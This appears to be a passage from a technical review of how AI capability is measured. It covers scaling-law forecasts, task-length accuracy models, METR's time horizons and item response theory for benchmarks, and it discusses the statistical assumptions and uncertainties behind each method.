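*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, improved suddenly, or got worse as loss fell. Small changes in method could alter the result. On one set of questions about short passages, changing the text used to measure loss changed which of two training datasets looked better. On another task, performance rose and fell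 in one study but followed a clean trend in a second study that presented the questions differently. The 39% is the share of tasks where a simple curve fitted the data, not the share where a forecast succeeded, and it comes from one study's choice of models and tasks.

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on each of 25 datasets. They fitted scaling laws to all the smaller sizes and tested how well these predicted the accuracy of the largest on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. Their standard method, the compute-based law mentioned earlier, predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Its average error was 6.5% of the true accuracy, or 3.1 percentage points. Predicting accuracy directly from compute gave errors of about 43%.

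This was a short extrapolation. The largest models used only about 2.3 times as much compute as the next size down, and training all the smaller sizes took roughly four-fifths as much compute as training the largest.

Removing the floor from the law for loss barely changed the average forecast error. The fitted exponent can depend heavily on the floor, so these forecasts cannot show which exponent is right.

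Magnusson and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts helped in choosing between datasets. For each pair, they checked whether a method picked the dataset that produced the better large model. One simple method was to train a model with 150 million weights on each dataset and compare the results. It picked correctly for about 80% of pairs, using about 2% of the compute needed for the large models. None of the eight scaling laws they tried was more accurate for the same compute.

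A scaling law can predict that one dataset will overtake another at larger sizes, which should in principle give it an advantage. But using one requires estimating a trend for each dataset, and errors in those trends can reverse a close comparison. A small model's ranking, by contrast, stays correct if the model underestimates every dataset's final accuracy by the same amount. The scaling laws were also at a disadvantage because, as described earlier, every run used the same ratio of data to model size.

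Tests on Delphi show one reason loss is easier to forecast than accuracy. Marin predicts accuracy on mathematics problems in two steps. It first predicts how much probability a model gives to a correct solution, then converts this to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) repeated the procedure and found that the S-shaped curve fitted well. When enough of the larger models were held out, however, the first step became inaccurate, which made the predicted accuracy wrong too.

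An S-shaped curve magnifies small errors where it is steep. On a logistic curve with a slope parameter of 20, an error of 0.02 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by about 10 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, but by less than 1 point when it is near 2%. A forecast can therefore look excellent while models still fail almost every problem, then become poor just as the models start to improve.

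Some of these difficulties can be reduced. Magnusson and colleagues found that the probability a small model gives to the correct answer often predicts how datasets will rank with a large model better than the small model's accuracy does. This measure could rank the datasets even on two programming tests that the small models could barely solve. Lourie and colleagues report in their 2026 review that loss corresponds closely to capability across model sizes and architectures as long as the training data stay the same. Forecasts are riskier when developers change the data, and many developers want to test such changes.

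### When prediction is enough

There is a good case for judging scaling laws by prediction alone. *Predict before you train* argues that a law is useful only if it predicts models outside the fit. A developer about to spend millions of dollars on a training run needs to know its likely loss, not whether the fitted loss floor equals the true unpredictability of language.

Some of the most accurate methods have no interpretable parameters. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that learns to forecast performance. Li and Liu's method predicted Delphi's larger runs with an average error of 0.0093, half that of the Delphi team's own forecasts. However, the team made its forecasts without knowing the results. When Li and Liu removed the Chinchilla law from their method, the error rose to 0.053, so the law was a useful starting point even though its own forecasts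 were off by 0.149.

Prediction alone is enough when the next run continues the same recipe in a direction that earlier tests covered, over a similar distance. The errors in those tests must also have been small compared with the difference that matters for the decision. For example, an error of 3 percentage points may be acceptable for planning a product but is too large for choosing between two datasets that differ by 1 point.

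A developer who wants to change the ratio of data to model size after testing only one ratio needs held-out runs for which different values of the relevant parameters give clearly different predictions. So does a researcher who wants to compare the exponents of two architectures or interpret a floor as a property of language. Accurate prediction of other new data is not enough for these purposes.

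## What do curves of accuracy against task length reveal about a model?

A language model that gets through ten steps of a calculation may fail when the same calculation has a thousand. The simplest explanation is that every step carries the same small risk *r* of an error. If errors at different steps are independent, and any error ruins the answer, the chance of completing *L* steps is

$$a = (1-r)^L$$

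With *r* = 0.0069, the language model completes 100 steps half the time, 200 steps a quarter of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in a thousand attempts.

If this formula held, *r* would be an unusually trustworthy parameter. Accuracy at one length would determine the whole curve, and halving *r* would double the length the language model can handle. Researchers could also check *r* without fitting a curve by counting the mistakes in individual steps that the language model fails to correct.

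### Errors that build up

The formula does not hold for the repetitive tasks that Raju and Netrapalli studied. They argue that the errors at different steps are related, because a transformer applies the same weights throughout an answer. They trace the errors to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. If it gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, the resulting errors recur at every step and grow with the length of the text. They turn this idea into a formula with four assumptions:

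1. For a given prompt and type of task, a small imaginary transformer could reproduce the language model's answers. It has the same structure as an ideal transformer that never makes mistakes, but slightly different weights.
2. At each step, the small transformer's internal output differs from the ideal one by an error vector. It produces a wrong token when the length of that vector exceeds a threshold τ.
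3. The largest error vector in an answer has *q* components. Across different inputs, each component follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance *v*.
4. The variance grows with the task's length *c* as *v* = σ²*c*^(2α).

The answer is correct if the largest error stays below the threshold. The sum of the *q* squared components, divided by *v*, has a chi-square distribution with *q* degrees of freedom, so the accuracy is

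$$a = P\!\left(\chi^2_q < \frac{q}{r\,c^{2\alpha}}\right) = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2r\,c^{2\alpha}}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}, \qquad r = \frac{q\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

Here γ(*s*, *x*) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of *t*^(*s*−1)*e*^(−*t*) from 0 to *x*, and Γ(*s*) is the same integral taken to infinity. When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*^(2α))). Raju and Netrapalli set α to 1 and fit *r* and *q*. They interpret *r* as a noise rate per token and *q* as the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong.

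The table compares a constant error rate with two versions of their formula. All three give an accuracy of about 50% at a length of 100.

| Length | Constant error rate | α = 1, *q* = 2 | α = ½, *q* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 75 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 150 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

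A constant error rate lowers accuracy from the first step. In Raju and Netrapalli's formula, accuracy stays almost perfect at first because errors below the threshold don't change the chosen token. It then falls quickly.

For very long tasks, the expansion in their appendix gives

$$a \approx \frac{1}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}+1\right)}\left(\frac{q}{2r\,c^{2\alpha}}\right)^{q/2}$$

so accuracy falls as *c*^(−αq). (The main text gives the exponent as 2αq, which does not follow from the formula.) This power law eventually falls more slowly than a constant error rate does. At a length of 1,600, the version with *q* = 2 still predicts success in about 1 of 370 attempts, compared with 1 of 65,000 for the constant rate.

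Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on three language models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of small multiplications and additions, a dynamic programming problem, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, multiplication and three forms of addition. They usually gave each language model 200 problems at each length, and they fitted *r* and *q* separately for each of the 24 combinations of task and language model. They judged the fitted curves by how closely they matched the data and did not test predictions at lengths left out of the fit.

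### The noise rate depends on the unit of length

A researcher who studies addition can define length as the number of digits in one number or in both. Counting both doubles *c*. If α = 1, dividing *r* by four offsets the doubling and leaves every prediction unchanged, so *r* can be read as a rate per token only after the researcher has chosen what to count.

The characteristic length, at which *rc*^(2α) equals 1, is easier to interpret. Accuracy at that length is between 55% and 68% for *q* between 1 and 14. For list reversal, the characteristic length is about 61 items for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 141 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ratio of 2.3 is a sounder basis for comparing the two models because it does not depend on the unit of length.

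### The choice of exponent

In theory, the exponent α depends on how the attention errors from different tokens combine. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, their variance grows in proportion to length, and α is ½. If they all push in the same direction, α is 1. Raju and Netrapalli refitted *r* and *q* with several values of α and averaged a measure of misfit over all tasks and language models. This measure, which they call χ², is the mean squared residual relative to the width of the confidence intervals.

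| α | Mean χ² |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.74 (best) | 0.48 |
| 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 2.00 | 0.61 |

This is close to a profile of α and is almost flat between ½ and 1, so the data cannot show whether the errors are independent, fully aligned or something in between.

The other parameters depend heavily on the choice of α. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the chain of multiplications and additions, *q* is 3.7 when α is ½ and 1.01 when α is 1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same task, *r* changes a hundredfold, from 0.00968 to 0.0000964, yet the characteristic length is about 102 or 103 either way. In the earlier table, too, the accuracies for *q* = 2 and *q* = 6 never differ by more than about 0.03, which is within the sampling error of 200 attempts. The two curves separate on very long tasks, but at a length of 1,000 the predicted success rates are 0.7% and 0.3%, which would take a few thousand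 attempts to tell apart.

Raju and Netrapalli do not fit α because fitting it would add a parameter and a risk of overfitting without clearly improving the fit. That is a good reason to fix α at some value, and a shared convention for that value lets researchers compare fits.

They chose 1 because the resulting *q* looks like a count of plausible wrong tokens, although they allow that the larger values might have a simple meaning too. This choice makes the interpretation of *q* circular, since its resemblance to a count is no longer evidence that it is one.

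### What to make of *q* = 13.9

The largest fitted *q* is 13.9, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the chain of multiplications and additions. Every intermediate result in that task is a whole number from −9 to 9. Raju and Netrapalli point out that there are at most 19 reasonable predictions at each step, so a value of 13.9 is possible.

The paper's other results make that reading doubtful. On the same task, *q* is 2.8 for DeepSeek R1 and 1.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In binary addition, where each digit has only one wrong alternative, *q* is 9.5, 5.2 and 8.1 for the three language models, but in ordinary decimal addition, where each digit has nine, it is only 1.5 for Flash and 2.3 for DeepSeek. These values might differ from the digit counts because the relevant alternatives arise in the intermediate reasoning, or because some tokens contain several digits. But nobody has counted those alternatives, and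 a count cannot explain the value of 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one form of addition.

It is safer to read *q* as a measure of how sharply accuracy falls as tasks get longer. The fitted curve for Flash falls from 90% to 10% accuracy between lengths of about 83 and 137. The curve for Pro falls to 90% at a length of about 80 and to 50% at nearly 200. The two models can therefore handle tasks of about the same length when a user needs 90% accuracy, but Pro can handle tasks almost twice as long when 50% is enough. This conclusion requires only that the curves fit the data, whatever *q* represents.

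### Two changes of prompt

As described in the first section, the formula failed completely on ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. This failure is evidence about the first assumption. If the language model switches between methods as the numbers get longer, no single small transformer can reproduce its answers. The formula fit again when the prompt listed explicit steps: split the numbers into digits, reverse the lists, pair the digits, add each pair, carry, and reassemble the result. The prompt left out the word "addition" to avoid triggering methods learned in training.

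That prompt also made the language model write out every intermediate step, which might have made its errors more regular even if it had never switched methods. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by comparing the model's reasoning on short and long additions under the original prompt.

A second change of prompt tests the proposal that errors occur when too much attention goes to irrelevant tokens. If so, labelling each digit with its place should help. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers by first rewriting them as polynomials, which pairs each digit with its own power of *x*. The fitted *r* fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, which raises the characteristic length from about 7 digits to 16, and Flash became more accurate than Pro was with the ordinary prompt.

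This result supports the idea that attention limits accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that the two parameters measure different things. A prompt that only sharpened attention should lower *r* without changing *q*, the number of plausible wrong tokens, but *q* rose from 2.5 to 4.6. The new prompt also prescribed a different method of multiplication, so either sharper attention or the new method could have been responsible.

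### METR's time horizon

Digits and list items are natural units of length for arithmetic, but software tasks have no such unit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a task's length by the time skilled people need to complete it, which led to the 50% time horizon described in the first section. They estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

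Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR built the current version of the test. It has 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks. Typically about four engineers attempted each one, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. METR then fits the logistic curve from the first section. On that curve, the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. The horizon for any other success rate *p* follows from the 50% horizon *h* and the slope β:

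$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a tenth if β is 0.6. Two language models with the same *h* can therefore differ greatly in the length of task they can complete reliably.

A language model with a 50% horizon of two hours may consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The slope of the fitted curve therefore depends partly on how much tasks of the same human length differ in difficulty for the model.

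### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The constant error rate returns in Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, with minutes of human time in place of steps. Ord found that METR's early results fit a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent which has not yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute's worth of work. Its success rate is then

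$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

and its 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, another edition of the essay, gives a possible reason: a task may consist of many steps, any of which can end the attempt.

This formula has no slope to fit, so it always predicts an 80% horizon that is 32% of the 50% horizon and a 99% horizon that is 1.4% of it.

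Ord later changed his mind. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a Weibull curve, which raises *t*/*h* in the formula above to a power *k*. A *k* of 1 gives a constant hazard, and a *k* below 1 gives one that declines. Hamilton found that the hazard probably declines, which would mean that agents do better than the half-life predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

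A fitted hazard can decline because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, even if the agent does not become more reliable as it works. Suppose that an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of 1 hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks and 45% on four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 73% at one hour would give only 28% at four. The fitted hazard declines because successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier half. GPT-5's results show that tasks of equal length differ this much. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to record when failures occur within attempts at the same task.

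The choice among these curves matters most away from the 50% point. In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, its top-scoring language model at the time, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. The table shows three curves with the same 50% horizon, two of which also match the 80% horizon.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Success on 48-hour tasks |
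|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 10 minutes | 3.9 hours | 12 hours | 6% |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 20 seconds | 71 minutes | 12 hours | 30% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.49 | 8 seconds | 71 minutes | 12 hours | 25% |

The logistic and Weibull curves made similarly good predictions in METR's cross-validation, so the existing data give little reason to prefer one. METR does not publish 99% horizons because a few broken tasks could distort them and estimating them would require many more very short tasks.

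### How far one horizon can move

When a language model is near the limit of the test, the curve fitted to its results depends heavily on details of the analysis. For example, METR altered the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make it shallower, which raises its estimate for long tasks. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Much of the apparent departure from Ord's half-life model therefore came from occasional failures on very easy tasks.

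METR also tried about ten other curves, including some that cap success at 99.5% and some that assume no particular formula. Reasonable choices of curve changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. The horizons of most language models further from the test's limit changed less. Until March 2026, METR's software also mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which raised the 50% horizons of recent language models by up to about 25%.

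The choice of tasks and errors in their recorded lengths matter at least as much:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard logistic fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Corrected for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

Removing the public tasks lowers the horizon by 40%. Almost all of that drop comes from the five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. METR found no sign that the model had memorized them.

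Task lengths need a correction for error because one engineer's time on a task often differs from the typical time by a factor of two or three. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the highest horizons. To estimate the correction, METR added random errors to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to no error. It considers the result very uncertain and could not rule out reductions in the horizon anywhere from 0% to 60%.

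All four estimates are inside the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports for Opus 4.6, although the lowest is only just inside. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the interval's width to the small number of very long tasks and the near-saturation of the test. Quoting "12 hours" without the interval would be a mistake, because the test can determine little at this level.

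### The doubling time

METR estimates the doubling time with a second fit, a straight line through the logarithm of each leading language model's 50% horizon plotted against its release date. The line's slope gives the time the horizon takes to double. The conference version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration from 2024. The reanalysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives about four months for METR's more recent fit.

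The doubling time can be more reliable than the horizons used to calculate it. If every recorded human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

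An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if true times were proportional to recorded times raised to the power 1.2, a doubling time of 4 months would really be 3.3 months. ErnestScribbler notes that such an error could arise if stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks, which they may have done, but this cannot be checked with METR's public data.

Even if the human times are right, multiplying them by the same factor may not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the logarithm of human time in the logistic formula with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 language models in METR's data, to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes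 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their formulas also predicted held-out results better than the logistic curve with a shared slope. They do not dispute the exponential trend, since release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, but their result makes it risky to treat each doubling of the horizon as the same improvement in ability.

The doubling time also depends on how one defines the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a language model is more reliable than METR's human participants, who also succeed less often on longer tasks. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

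Geometry can explain much of the difference, because the point where two nearly parallel lines cross moves a long way when either line shifts slightly. If the human curve is also logistic, with slope *b*, and both slopes stay fixed, then doubling *h* multiplies the length at which the curves cross by 2^(β/(β−*b*)). A human slope 72% as steep as the language model's makes the exponent 3.6, which is the ratio of 6.8 to 1.9. Small errors in the slopes would also greatly change the doubling time of the crossing length.

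Forecasts also need an assumption about the shape of the trend. METR found that an exponential curve fit the data for language models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects an S-shaped trend because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve would not determine where it levels off. The title of *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* states the opposing view.

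### Longer tasks and different ones

The choice of tasks can change the trend as well as individual horizons. When METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, most new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals, but the estimated growth trend changed slightly. By May, the larger set was also no longer hard enough for the best language models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

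METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

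Longer tasks can narrow the interval around a high horizon, but they cannot show that the horizon applies to other kinds of work. The same update included tasks that depend on judgment, and the language models did worse on them than on coding. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations of AI systems useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In explaining its measure, METR warns that the tasks behind the published horizons are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can check. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

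## What do ability scores from item response models measure?

METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long humans take to complete it. Most benchmarks don't record human working time, so researchers use item response theory, which jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

### A scale with no natural zero or unit

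The simplest version is the Rasch model:

$$P = \sigma(\theta - b)$$

Here *P* is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the test taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function. A test taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a*, which sets how sharply success rises with ability around that point:

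$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon as θ, the logarithm of human time as *b*, and β as *a*. But METR measures difficulty separately, whereas an item response model has to estimate it. The answers alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. The table shows two invented language models and two questions on each of three scales.

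| | First scale | Lowered by 1.5 | Multiplied by 100, then raised by 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of A | 1 | −0.5 | 600 |
| Ability of B | 2 | 0.5 | 700 |
| Easy question (*b*, *a*) | 0, 1 | −1.5, 1 | 500, 0.01 |
| Hard question (*b*, *a*) | 1.5, 2 | 0, 2 | 650, 0.02 |
| A's chance on the easy and hard questions | 73%, 27% | 73%, 27% | 73%, 27% |
| B's chance on the easy and hard questions | 88%, 73% | 88%, 73% | 88%, 73% |
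| B's ability divided by A's | 2 | −1 | 1.17 |
| Gap in ability divided by gap in difficulty | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

B is "twice as able" as A only on the first scale, so the ratio reflects the scale and not the language models. All three scales preserve the order of A and B and the ratio of one gap to another. The size of a single gap, such as 1 or 100 points, is meaningful only once researchers fix the scale by convention. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, compares ability to temperature in Celsius, where 20° is not twice as hot as 10°.

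If the Rasch model holds, a gap of 1 in ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on every question, because the slope is always 1. Researchers can test whether this factor is constant for language models by asking each question many times and measuring the odds directly, which is rarely possible with people. In the two-parameter model, the factor depends on the question. In the table, it is 2.7 on the easy question and 7.4 on the hard one.

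The spacing of abilities also depends on how the formula is written. If we write *u* for *e*^θ and *v* for *e*^*b*, the Rasch model becomes *P* = *u*/(*u* + *v*). If ability rises linearly when measured by θ, it rises exponentially when measured by *u*. Both forms make exactly the same predictions, so we cannot tell from the answers whether θ or *u* is the "real" ability.

The formula even affects which language model is rated more able. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two language models with equal accuracy can receive different abilities if they miss questions with different discriminations. Suppose C solves only the easy question in the table and D only the hard one. Both are 50% accurate, so the Rasch model gives them the same ability. The two-parameter model gives correct answers more weight on questions with higher discrimination, so its best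 estimates are 0.7 for C and 1.7 for D.

Leaderboards on which people vote for the better of two answers use a closely related formula, the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that language model A beats B is σ(θ_A − θ_B), so the opponent takes the place of the question. Elo ratings use the same curve in other units. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance. Adding 1,000 points to every rating doesn't change any prediction. The ratings also assume that language models can be ranked in a single order, so they cannot describe a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

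### Language models as test takers

Educational testers often calibrate their questions on thousands of people, whereas researchers who study language models usually have many more questions than test takers. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, stress that asking one language model the same question repeatedly does not make up for having few test takers. A thousand repetitions determine the model's chance of success very precisely but give only one point on the question's curve. Estimating the curve's slope requires test takers of different abilities.

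Many language models also share training data or descend from the same base model, so they tend to fail the same questions. If 100 language models belong to ten families of ten, and the errors of models in the same family have a correlation of 0.5, an average over all 100 is only about as precise as an average over 18 unrelated models.

Takayama and Shimizu simulated 25 to 1,000 independent test takers answering 100 questions. The errors in the questions' estimated difficulty and discrimination shrank with the square root of the number of test takers, so halving these errors takes four times as many test takers (here, language models). The errors in the test takers' estimated ability shrank with the square root of the number of questions. Benchmarks often have thousands of questions, so ability estimates are usually much more precise than estimates of a single question's properties.

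Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*. They had 17 language models grade students' science answers and treated each answer as a test question. In a parameter recovery test, true and estimated values correlated at 0.998 or higher for ability but at about 0.90 for difficulty. When they split the real data in half at random, the two estimates of ability correlated at about 0.99. The two estimates of difficulty, each from half of the language models, correlated at 0.79. Closely related models can end up in different halves of such a split, so difficulties may agree less well between unrelated models.

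Discrimination is even harder to estimate. If every language model above some ability solves a question and every one below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the best estimate is infinite. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading the highest estimates can be. They tested up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, fitted the two-parameter model to half of the language models, and picked the 25 questions with the highest estimated discriminations. In the other half, the estimates for those questions were only 28% as large on one benchmark and 38% as large on another. Adding prior distributions that pull extreme values toward typical ones raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

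The Rasch model avoids the problem by assuming that all items have the same discrimination, and Cong and colleagues chose a version of it partly for that reason. But this assumption is often false, and likelihood-ratio tests rejected it on all eight safety benchmarks.

Researchers can also get more information from language models that output the probability of each answer option, which is usually less noisy than a single right or wrong answer. Takayama and Shimizu developed a method that combines both kinds of data. In their simulations, which started with 100 test takers with right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 with probabilities improved the estimates of the question parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. This assumes that both kinds of data have the same average for a given ability and question.

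They then applied the method to MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using 6,544 entries from two leaderboards. Even with so many entries, 3,697 questions (26%) had an estimated discrimination of zero. The chance of answering such a question correctly does not rise with ability, so its difficulty is undefined. In high school mathematics, this was true of 121 of the 270 questions.

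One possible cause is an error in the answer key, which would mark stronger language models wrong for correct answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses response patterns to find such questions. Other questions may be too hard for almost every language model in the sample, and testing stronger models could later reveal a slope.

### What a proof of identifiability guarantees

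Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Latency-Response Theory Model* that the parameters of one item response model are structurally identifiable. Their model uses the length of a language model's written reasoning as well as the correctness of its answers. Each language model has an ability θ and a "speed" τ. The chance of a correct answer depends on θ through an S-shaped curve very similar to the logistic, and the logarithm of the reasoning length falls as τ rises. The two traits have a correlation ρ across language models.

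The proof requires at least three questions whose answers depend on ability and three whose reasoning lengths depend on speed. To see why three are enough, suppose each question has a loading, which measures how strongly success on it depends on ability. The underlying correlation between two questions is the product of their loadings, so a correlation of 0.56 could come from loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, or of 0.9 and about 0.62. This is the same ambiguity as in *y* = *abx*. A third question adds two more correlations. If these are 0.48 and 0.42, the loadings must be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, apart from a reversal of all three signs. The proof also requires the discriminations to have a positive sum, which rules out that reversal.

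The theorem covers each question parameter and ρ, but it does not guarantee precise estimates from a real sample. It says nothing about whether θ is mathematical ability or something else that helps on the same questions. It also takes the following for granted:

- The formulas for correctness and reasoning length are right.
- The two traits follow a joint normal distribution, with means of 0 and variances of 1. This convention sets the zero point and the unit.
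- The language models are independent of one another.
- Once the traits are known, the remaining variation in answers and lengths is independent from question to question.

The independence of the test takers is doubtful in the paper's own application. Xu and colleagues ran just over 80 language models with two styles of prompt and analyzed 138 test takers. Many pairs of test takers are therefore probably the same model run with different prompts.

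In all four mathematics benchmarks tested, stronger language models reasoned at greater length, so length helps to estimate ability. If the correlation ρ between speed and ability is −0.8, knowing a language model's speed adds about as much information as three well-chosen questions with a discrimination of 1. But a language model that is merely long-winded also gets a higher ability estimate. If its speed is one standard deviation below average, its estimated ability is 0.8 standard deviations above average before it has answered any questions.

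### Joining 38 benchmarks into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

Here *C*ₘ is the capability of language model *m*, *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores of 179 language models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark.

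Language models that took different benchmarks can be compared only if those benchmarks are linked by models that took more than one. Suppose one group of language models took only the first benchmark and another group took only the second. A researcher could add 10 to every capability and difficulty in the second group without changing any prediction, so comparing capabilities between the groups would be meaningless. If two language models of different capability had taken both benchmarks, their scores would fix the position and unit of one group's scale relative to the other's. Ho and colleagues therefore kept only language models with scores on at least four benchmarks. They fixed the overall scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

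On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best language models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That number depends on using WinoGrande as the anchor; with a benchmark four times as steep, the same progress would be 2.2 units a year. It is safer to say that a year's progress was about as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

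A straight-line trend also assumes that the logistic curve spaces capabilities correctly. Under that curve, raising a score from 90% to 99% takes slightly more capability than raising it from 50% to 90%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, under which the first increase takes less than a quarter as much capability as the second. The two fit about equally well, with an *R*² of 0.86 for the logistic curve and 0.87 for the straight line. Overlap between benchmarks reduces the problem, because a language model near the top of one benchmark is often in the middle of another. Still, whether progress appears steady or accelerating depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve.

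The capabilities account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a measure with a different origin, so equal steps in capability correspond roughly to equal multiples of human working time. The growth rate is also fairly stable when the benchmarks change. In 100 fits that each left out some benchmarks at random, the median growth rate was 0.54 units a year. It fell to 0.42 when Ho and colleagues included sparse data from before 2023.

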